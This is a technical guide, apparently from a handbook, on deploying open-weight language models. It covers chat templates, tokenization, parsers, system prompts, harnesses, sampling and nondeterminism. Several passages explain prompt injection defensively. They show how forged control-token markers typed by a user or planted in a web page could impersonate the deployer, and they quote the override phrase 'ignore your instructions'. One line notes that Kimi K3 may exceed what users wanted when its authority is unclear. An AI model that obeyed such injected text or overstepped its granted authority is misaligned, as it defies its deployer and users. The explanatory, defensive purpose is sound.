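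A user of the smaller gpt-oss-20b reported a much larger effect on Hugging Face. The template lists "commentary" as a valid channel even when the request contains no tools. The user removed it in those cases and ran part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The run used a mode that describes the functions in ordinary prompt text and reads the calls from the model's answer.

| Test | Original template | "Commentary" removed |
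|---|---|---|
| live_simple | 3.1% | 36.7% |
| live_relevance | 3.1% | 41.4% |
| simple_java | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| simple_python | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| multi_turn_base | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| irrelevance | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The only score that fell, on the irrelevance test, is the most informative. None of the functions in that test fits the request, so the correct response is to call nothing, and a missing answer counts as correct. The user found that the original template led to silent failures, so the earlier 99.9% was probably a symptom of the fault. The model may have been writing its calls to the commentary channel, which the benchmark didn't check.

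This is one user's report on one benchmark, with no result from a trusted deployment for comparison. The user also claimed that the mismatch breaks the model on nearly every task without tool calls, but the benchmark tests only function calling, so it can't support that claim. Even the improved scores are low, which suggests that something else was wrong or that the model does poorly in this mode. A deployer of gpt-oss-20b should test the change on its own requests before adopting it.

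One person who replied was concerned that changing the list of channels when a conversation first uses a tool would make the stored prefix useless. They then realised that the existing template already changed another line near the top when this happened, so the fix would not make caching any worse.

### Why Kimi K3 builds tokens directly

An ordinary template gives the tokenizer plain text that doesn't record which characters came from the template and which from the user. If a user types the exact characters of an end marker, the tokenizer may turn them into the real control token. The user could then close their own message early and add a forged one that appears to come from the deployer. An attacker could do the same through a web page that an agent reads with a tool.

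Kimi K3's Python program avoids this by keeping the prompt in labelled segments. Baseten's *Making Kimi K3 tokenization 18x faster for million-token agentic workloads* explains that each segment carries a flag for whether control tokens are allowed in it. The flag is on for the structural parts and off for text from users and tools, so the same characters become a control token in one place and ordinary text in the other. vLLM turns K3's prompts into token numbers immediately because converting the finished text later would lose this distinction. The method stops forged markers, but a model can still follow harmful instructions written in plain words.

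A proposed replacement for K3's tokenizer shows how easily a deployer could lose this protection, because tests on normal text would not reveal the problem. A reviewer on Hugging Face compared it with the original on 1,016 strings in English, Chinese, code and random characters, and the token numbers matched every time. The reviewer then switched control tokens off and encoded a sentence containing the characters of K3's end-of-message marker. The original tokenizer split the sentence into eight ordinary tokens. The replacement accepted the setting but ignored it, and produced four tokens, including the real marker, 163586.

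K3 was released without a Jinja template, so the company Unsloth published a community version within hours. According to a contributor on Hugging Face, its output differed from Moonshot's in every conversation that declared tools. The contributor wrote another version, compared it with Moonshot's code on 24,000 random conversations, and found no differences. This version still failed in another user's copy of llama.cpp when a tool result followed a tool call, because a variable called "items" clashed with a built-in function of the same name. Renaming the variable fixed the problem.

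The contributor's template will probably also still differ from Moonshot's program in how it writes tool-call arguments. OpenAI-style APIs return a tool call's arguments as one string of JSON, a common format for structured data. Moonshot's program can take that string apart and write each argument in K3's own style. The template language can't do this, so the contributor's version writes the string in a fallback form that Moonshot's program uses only for arguments it can't read. Servers can avoid the problem by converting the string before they apply the template. Even a template that reproduces Moonshot's text exactly doesn't by itself keep a user's characters from becoming control tokens, because it only produces text.

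### Reading the output back

K3's output has marked regions for the reasoning, the reply and any tool calls. Each call gives the tool's name, then the name, type and value of each argument. vLLM's parser copies arguments of type "string" exactly as written and decodes the others as JSON. In a call to a weather service, for example, it would copy the name of the city and convert the number of days from text to a number.

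The parser relies on the engine to deliver the markers intact. Engines normally remove control tokens before showing text to a user, and vLLM can also put spaces between them, so the K3 parser switches both behaviours off. When the server sends the answer piece by piece, the parser holds back any text that might begin a marker and sends each tool call only once it is complete.

The parser tolerates some bad output. If an argument isn't valid JSON, it passes the raw text to the client. It drops a call that has no tool name. If the parser fails unexpectedly, it logs the error on the server and returns the model's entire output as the reply, so the user may see markers and half-finished calls. This is more lenient than discarding a sound call, as K2's parser did, but the client has to check the arguments it receives.

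K3's prompts distinguish real markers from ordinary characters by their token IDs, but the parser works on text, where the two look the same. Because of this design, the parser cuts an argument off early if it contains the characters of its own closing marker. This will hardly ever happen in a weather query, but it could easily happen when a coding agent edits the source code of a K3 parser.

### Finding the fault

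Template faults seem to be common. The contributor who wrote the K3 template also maintains ChatLint, a template checker, and reports that only 14 of the 786 templates in its collection pass without an error or warning. *Tool-calling compatibility*, another developer's set of tests, loaded 18 templates in August 2026 and recorded nine failures of required behaviour. Many of these faults may never affect an answer, but neither project runs the models to check.

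A deployer who suspects a formatting problem should check the stages in the order in which the data passes through them:

1. **Rendered text.** Put the same conversation through the developer's published code and through the server, and compare the results character by character. The conversation should include an earlier tool call with an empty message, its result, and a second question. This would have caught K2's missing cue and the printed list. Fireworks AI advises comparing the template with the developer's own API too, because the published template may itself be wrong.
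2. **Token IDs.** Two prompts can look identical and still contain different tokens. This is where a duplicated start token or a forged marker shows up. With K3 it is the comparison that counts, because the text alone doesn't determine the tokens.
3. **Raw output.** Send the correct prompt to the endpoint that simply continues it, and read what the model writes, markers included. If the output is still bad, the cause is more likely to be the sampling settings, the precision or the engine.
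4. **Parsed output.** Compare the raw output with what the client receives. If the model wrote a sound tool call and the client didn't get it, the parser is at fault.

The order of the checks matters because a bad prompt can look like a parser problem. Parser failures revealed K2's malformed call IDs, but correcting the prompts fixed most of them. An engineer who started with the parser might have made it more tolerant and left the prompts broken. The last check needs two runs, one with the answer sent all at once and one with it streamed, because vLLM's K3 parser uses different code for each.

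## System prompts and the software around the model

Once the prompt format is correct, the deployer has to decide what to put in the prompt. One part is the system prompt, and most of the rest comes from the harness, also called a scaffold, the software that fetches documents, runs tools, trims old messages and controls when the model runs again.

### Where the system prompt gets its authority

A system prompt is text near the start of the sequence. It affects the output without changing the weights, because the model computes the probability of every new token from all the text before it. An instruction to answer in one sentence makes a long explanation unlikely, and an instruction to teach young children makes simple words more likely.

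A model gives the system prompt priority over the user's messages only because it was trained to. Developers show the model conversations with conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's API reference defines developer messages as instructions to follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". OpenAI's ranking for gpt-oss also puts the developer above the user, and it puts tool results last. If a tool fetches a web page containing the words "ignore your instructions", the model should therefore disregard them.

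No software enforces this ranking, and models don't always keep to it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal ranking. A company that must never refund more than $100 should put that limit in its payment code as well as in the prompt.

### Defaults, and what overwriting them removes

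OpenAI's formatting code for gpt-oss automatically fills in a system message. Durner points out in *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* that this message contains the sentence "You are ChatGPT", along with the date and the reasoning level. The deployer's instructions go in the developer message and normally add to these defaults, so a company's assistant may introduce itself as ChatGPT unless the company gives it another name.

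A programmer who builds the prompt by hand can overwrite the whole system message, including the date and the reasoning level. The model can then only infer the date from training text that ends in June 2024, and the operator no longer controls the setting that changed gpt-oss-120b's AIME scores so much. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning level from OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, and that the model performed the same at all three levels.

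In Kimi's *Thinking Models*, a page of Moonshot AI's API documentation, the basic examples for K2.6 and K2.7 Code have the system prompt "You are Kimi.", while those for the newer K3 have none. According to a guide from Tabbit, Moonshot still recommends using K3's system prompt to state the limits of the model's authority, and warns that K3 can do more than the user wanted when those limits are unclear.

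Developers also write special prompts for their benchmark runs. In the model card for K2 Thinking (as hosted by FriendliAI), Moonshot discloses that it rewrote the system prompt to suit most of its coding tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax ran several coding tests in Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, but replaced the agent's default system prompt. A deployer who uses the same weights with a different prompt shouldn't assume that these scores still apply.

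### Published prompts from a closed-model company

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which show how much of a product's behaviour a company can set after training. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added instructions for Claude to refuse requests for song lyrics, except for songs and poems first published before 1929, and not to draw well-known characters. Claude should also keep its answers short, avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", and not apologise to users who are needlessly rude.

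Some instructions make up for outdated training data. Earlier prompts included a passage about the US presidency because Claude would otherwise deny that Trump was president. Willison found that Anthropic removed the passage for Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

The system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and its updates don't apply to the Claude API. The published prompt also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations, the answer included rules that aren't in the published prompt and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions. That explanation is probably right, but a model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence.

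Readers also can't tell from the prompts which instructions have any effect. A rule may repeat what the model already learned in training, or the model may often ignore it. If a rule disappears, Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model, moved the rule to an unpublished block or given up on it. A deployer who copies the prompt into an open-weight model doesn't get Claude's training or tools, so the model may behave quite differently from Claude.

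### How much wording, length and order matter

Older chat models could be very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. It also cites a study of 20 models whose ranking changed when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites differences of up to 76 points from formatting alone.

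Current reasoning models seem much steadier on short questions. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. Repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. With only 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so this test can't detect small effects.

Models still struggle to follow long lists of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and required phrases. With 80 rules, no model produced any answer that followed them all. This measure is strict, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in under 2% of its answers. But it is relevant to deployers who need every rule followed.

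*Instruction Capacity* (2026) counted individual rules instead. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text with others. It could handle 37 or 38 such rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

The best prompt layout varies between models. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message changed how well four of the five models did, but the better place differed between models. No model did reliably better with Markdown formatting, and one open-weight Qwen model did better with plain text. The order of worked examples in a prompt can also matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites work from 2022 in which reordering them changed accuracy a lot, and the best order for one model often didn't suit another.

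A single line in a system prompt can measurably worsen a model's output. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

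### Why a tuned prompt may not suit the next model

Anthropic wrote that line because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 received it too, and its score also fell by 3%. Many prompts collect corrections like this, which remain when the deployer replaces the model, even if the new model doesn't have the faults they address.

Prompts optimised for one model have had mixed results on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 transfers between models and fell in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for other models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, though generally by less, and in a few cases did worse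 than the original prompt. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that had consistently improved Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt.

An old prompt is therefore a reasonable first draft for a new model, but it still needs testing, because in the chess study it did harm about a third of the time.

### What the harness contributes

The model stores nothing between requests, so the harness has to send all the information it needs each time. With retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and inserts the most relevant passages. A memory feature saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them later. When the conversation history gets too long, the harness deletes or summarises part of it.

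Sending more text doesn't always help. In a second experiment, Eliav gave models up to 512,000 tokens of facts about a fictional universe. Recall stayed near perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy varied by 48 points depending on whether the same facts appeared as a table, a list, plain lines or prose. The models never invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about missing facts, but near their limits they refused to answer most questions.

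Trimming the conversation history can be harmless if the harness does it well. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when its harness condensed the history once it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with the full million-token window, according to Moonshot AI. But trimming can also remove something essential, such as a tool definition. K3 lets a client add a tool during a conversation by defining it in a system message. According to Kimi's quickstart, the server doesn't store this message, so the model loses the tool if the harness trims it.

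The choice of harness can change a model's score more than the choice between leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. In another case, Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changed the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a related test.

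Leaderboard entries can differ in other ways, so a controlled study is better evidence. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five closed models in three harnesses on the same general-assistant tasks, following a preregistered plan. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes attempts affected by a software bug, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. One harness also had different web tools, which may explain part of the difference.

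K3's scores, by contrast, differed by less than a point between coding agents in Moonshot's two comparisons, so the harness can also have little effect. Random variation can make that effect look larger. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's result by up to four tasks out of 15, but repeating another model's run with identical settings moved its result by two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how well harnesses agreed on the ranking of models, with results ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. A model's leaderboard position may therefore be of little use to a deployer who runs it in a different harness.

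### Returning earlier reasoning

Developers must also decide whether the harness should send the model its earlier reasoning. MiniMax (2025) measured how this choice affects its open-weight model M2.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
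| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax blames the losses it saw in practice largely on OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format. The format has no standard way to send reasoning back to the model, so a client that follows it correctly can still make the model perform worse.

Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning always present. K2.7 Code also requires the earlier reasoning, K2.6 makes it optional between turns, and K2.5 doesn't support it. Together AI, which also hosts K3, tells programmers in its *Kimi K3 quickstart* to send each reply back whole, including the reasoning. Moonshot began checking for this in its own API after users of K2 Thinking reported strange benchmark scores, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. A deployer who hosts the weights has to write a similar check.

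K3's model card contains an example that works as a quick test of whether the model still receives its earlier reasoning. The model lists five numbers in its reasoning but gives only three in its reply, and the user then asks for the other two. If the client, server or template has dropped the reasoning, the model won't have the other two numbers in its input and will probably make them up.

The loss is hard to notice in ordinary use. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

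However, keeping all the reasoning isn't always best, as OpenAI's opposite rule for gpt-oss suggests. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 80% of the reasoning blocks after each step of DeepSeek V4 Flash's work, starting with the most predictable. Over 260 tasks, the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the model processed 25.5% fewer input tokens. They conclude that an agent can safely discard its reasoning once the useful part exists elsewhere, such as in a file or a tool's output. This fits MiniMax's results, in which coding performance fell least, since a coding agent saves much of its work in files. The developer's instructions for each model are the best default, and a deployer who wants to save tokens should test any departure from them.

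### Testing changes

A deployer should keep the system prompt, tool descriptions, and retrieval and trimming settings under version control, like any other code. The deployer should also record the checkpoint and engine version with each test result, so that someone can restore the exact set-up.

As with quantisation, the test cases should come from real use, including requests where users reported a failure. The set should stay the same from one version to the next. Before changing anything, the deployer should run the current set-up several times to see how much the score varies by chance. Each later test should change only one thing, such as a sentence, a tool or a rule for trimming. Deleting the lines of an old prompt one at a time also helps, because a shorter prompt has fewer rules for the model to break.

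A deployer should hold back some of the test cases until after choosing a prompt. Suppose the deployer tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance shifts each score by about 2 points. The highest-scoring prompt will look, on average, nearly 4 points better than it really is. Scoring it on the held-back cases gives a fairer estimate, because they played no part in the choice.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and releases riskier changes gradually. Deployers of open-weight models should also run such tests after every update to the engine or chat template, because either can change the model's input. When they replace the model, they should compare the old prompt with a very short one before adapting the old one.

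## Sampling settings, reasoning effort and repeatability

A deployer can load the right weights and format every prompt correctly but still get poor answers if the sampling settings are poorly chosen. These settings control how the engine picks tokens from the model's scores, and most engines accept a wide range of values without an error.

### From scores to a token

If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

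pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 4, 3 and 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.6, they are 83.6%, 15.8% and 0.6%. As the temperature approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%. When the temperature is set to exactly zero, engines always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

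A real vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are bad choices at any given point. Each bad token is very unlikely, but together they can have a noticeable probability. Truncation rules remove them before sampling.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Example at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k highest-scoring tokens | k = 2 keeps A and B |
| Top-p | The smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p | 0.95 keeps A and B, which add up to 96.5% |
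| Min-p | Every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability | 0.1 sets the bar at 7.05%, which keeps A and B |

The engine then rescales the remaining probabilities. With top-p at 0.95, A rises to 73.1% and B to 26.9%.

Top-k gives the same result whether the engine applies it before or after the temperature, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. The order does matter for top-p and min-p, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out, and llama.cpp truncates first by default. In the example, a temperature of 2 raises C to 12.2%, so an engine that applies the temperature first keeps C under a top-p of 0.95, while one that truncates first removes it. Two servers with identical settings can therefore behave differently unless the temperature is 1.0.

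Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance. A third kind, usually called the repetition penalty, divides positive scores by a constant and multiplies negative ones by it. If A has already appeared, a presence penalty of 1.5 lowers its score to 2.5 and its probability from 70.5% to 34.8%, which makes B the most likely token. These penalties can stop a model from repeating itself, but they also penalise text that has to repeat, such as variable names in code.

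### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to get varied text at high temperatures without nonsense. In one example, the model has to supply the next word in a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" is 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". Min-p allows many more words when the probability is spread over many possible continuations of a story.

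Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and variety, and their paper won a prominent place at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their Mistral 7B model scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at temperature 1.5. At temperature 0.7, it scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p, so someone who wanted correct answers would have used the lower temperature. On GPQA, their other main test, min-p always scored between 24% and 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

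Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original paper had left out a third of its human ratings, those for plain sampling with no truncation. After correcting for the number of tests, they found min-p significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons on the full ratings in the high-diversity setting. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human study. Schaeffer and colleagues say min-p led in that study only under conditions where all methods scored worse than they did under other conditions.

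The critics also used about 6,000 GPU-hours to test four sampling methods on GSM8K, with the same amount of tuning for each. In a blog post of the same name (2025), Schaeffer reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of 18 models, and that top-p did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p did better for two Gemma models.

The critics' evidence is stronger for ordinary use, where min-p does not consistently beat well-tuned alternatives. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) explains that most of these rules keep the top part of the same ranked list and differ only in where they cut it. This is one reason their results are similar. A deployer will probably gain more from using the developer's recommended values than from switching to a different rule.

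### Why greedy decoding can cause loops

Developers usually train reasoning models by sampling many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, so the model learns to do well with the sampling settings used for those attempts. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can make a reasoning model repeat itself in a loop.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on AIME problems at six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 text units at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and the smaller ones looped more often. At temperature zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of answers to hard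 problems and 13% of answers to easy ones.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that loops come partly from imperfect learning. Suppose that in the training text, the next useful step follows 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. If a small model hasn't learned which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. The restatement, at 30%, is then the most likely choice. Greedy decoding picks it, reaches almost the same situation and picks it again.

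*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repeating a sentence once usually made the model more likely to repeat it again. With greedy decoding, nothing breaks this cycle, and according to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), the model may keep repeating itself until it reaches the token limit.

At temperature 1, the small model in the example tries one of the five steps 70% of the time, so it soon leaves the loop. But the higher temperature doesn't help it identify the right step. This is consistent with the results of Pipis and colleagues, who found that raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

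A temperature that is too high causes a different problem, because the model picks unlikely options more often. If a model chose between A, B and C 1,000 times, it would pick C about 6 times at a temperature of 0.6, 35 times at 1.0 and 54 times at 1.2. With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1.0, it would never pick C. The risk grows with the length of the answer because small changes add up, as they do with rounding errors from quantisation.

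### What developers recommend

The table compares settings from Moonshot AI and Qwen.

| Model and mode | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, official API | 1.0 | 0.95 | Not listed | 0 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's agentic benchmarks | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | Not listed | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6, non-thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | Not listed | 0 |
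| Qwen3.8, thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8, non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 1.5 if quantised |

The K2.6 values come from Kimi's *模型参数参考*, a reference page for API parameters, and the Qwen3.8 values come from Qwen's model card. Both developers recommend a lower temperature when the model answers without reasoning first. Qwen's recommended temperature for thinking rose from 0.6 in Qwen3 to 1.0 in Qwen3.8, so a deployer who upgrades and keeps the old settings will run the new model at a lower temperature than Qwen recommends.

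NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* advises against using greedy decoding for Qwen3-8B because it can cause "endless repetitions". Qwen suggests a presence penalty of 1.5 for quantised versions of the model, also to limit repetition. But Qwen's documentation for a related model warns that a high penalty can occasionally make that model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

Model cards can also give conflicting settings. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the Hugging Face user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave two sets of values for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode. One had a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, and the other had a top-p of 1.0 and a top-k of 40.

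### Moonshot's enforced settings

Kimi traced a "significant portion" of the strange benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking to misused decoding settings, though it gives no exact figure. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode in its API. It has kept this policy for newer models, and Kimi says that requests to K3 and K3.1 Pro with any other value return an error.

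Moonshot had previously adjusted settings without returning an error. Its Anthropic-compatible API for the original Kimi K2 multiplied the requested temperature by 0.6, so a program that asked for 1.0 got 0.6, the value Moonshot recommended for that model. This helped existing programs work well with K2, but if their developers switched to a host without that conversion, the same request would run at 1.0. An error is less convenient, but programmers can see from it that something needs to change.

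Enforcing sampling settings in Moonshot's API doesn't protect people who use the weights elsewhere, since other hosts can accept any values. It also prevents Moonshot's customers from repeating its agentic benchmarks exactly, because those used a top-p of 1.0, which the API doesn't allow. Someone who hosts K3 can use either 1.0 or the API's value.

### Reasoning effort and output limits

Low reasoning effort can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for gpt-oss-120b on AIME, while the answers remain fluent and well formatted. The effort setting can also fail to reach the model, as happened with gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure.

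Reasoning effort levels differ between models. K3 has low, high and max (the default), while Qwen3.8 has low, medium and xhigh (the default). "Low" in one model may allow far more reasoning than "low" in another, so a deployer who changes models needs to compare accuracy and token use again. With K3, it is best to choose a level before a conversation starts, because changing it later makes the cached prefix useless and the server has to process the whole conversation again.

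An output limit can do similar damage, because in most APIs it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no answer, and a benchmark program may count this as wrong. For example, a limit of 16,384 tokens would cut off many of gpt-oss-20b's responses on AIME, where it averaged more than 20,000 tokens.

Hosts set different output token limits for the same model. Kimi's API allows K3 131,072 tokens by default and up to 1,048,576 on request. NVIDIA's documentation for its hosted K3, *Request response from the model*, lists a maximum of 65,536. Moonshot allowed 98,304 when it tested K2.6 on AIME. A deployer should therefore record why each answer ended. OpenAI-style APIs return this as a "finish reason", and the value "length" means the answer hit the limit.

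Lowering the effort doesn't always shorten the reasoning. In *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a Hugging Face user describes running Qwen3.8-27B on a small workstation with low effort and a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens. On large coding tasks, the model still wrote 20,000 to more than 55,000 tokens of reasoning, which took 45 minutes or longer. This is a single report, and the server may have ignored both settings. A hard output limit would have stopped the model, but the user would not have received an answer.

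### Why temperature zero can give different answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

*Notes & Learnings* (2025) gives an example with 16-bit numbers, which must be whole numbers between 1,024 and 2,048. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253 after rounding, and adding another 23.4 gives 1,276. But adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,277.

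A language model computes each score from many long sums. When a GPU has a large batch to process, it can give each core complete sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which can slightly change the scores. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so their requests can affect the scores for someone else's prompt. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight difference can change which token is chosen, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

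In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a server gives different results for the same request mainly because its batches vary. They argued that GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed, are rarely the cause. If a server runs exactly the same batch twice, the results are usually identical to the last bit. Willison's *11th September 2025* (2025) quotes their point that varying batches cause the same problem in services running on CPUs.

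*Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when it was sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued one way and eight another.

The output of a mixture-of-experts model can also vary with other people's requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that in some designs each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens, so those requests can affect which experts a token uses.

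### Making answers repeatable

Thinking Machines solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The attention kernel, for example, splits a sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels are slower, though, because a fixed method can't adapt to keep every core busy. In one test, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

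Other engines soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two of the three attention back ends it tested. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments. On a shared server, one user's need for repeatable answers can also slow down everyone else. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed the special kernels cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

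Two newer systems try to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them with a fixed-size computation, and rolls back if the results differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to repeatable sizes so the engine can keep using fast kernels designed for those sizes.

Batch invariance is still a beta feature in vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The tested models it lists include gpt-oss and several versions of DeepSeek, but none of the Kimi models.

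Even with these modes switched on, results can vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vLLM and SGLang produced exactly the same scores when the batch changed, the prompt was split differently or a cached prefix was reused. It also compared scores computed during decode with scores for the same text computed during prefill. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but both engines' special modes had mismatches in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Many of these differences would be too small to change a token, but they show that a deployer needs to test the exact model and engine.

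Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but completed sessions more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't serve K3.

To repeat an output at temperatures above zero, the engine also needs the same random numbers. Many engines add random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every score and pick the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. A seed is a number that determines the noise. NVIDIA promises in its documentation for hosted K3 that a fixed seed will reproduce the same results, but this isn't guaranteed if the scores change with the batch.

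Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when a second system re-examined an existing answer using the same seed. If exactly 98% matched and the differences were independent, about 13% of 100-token answers would match completely.

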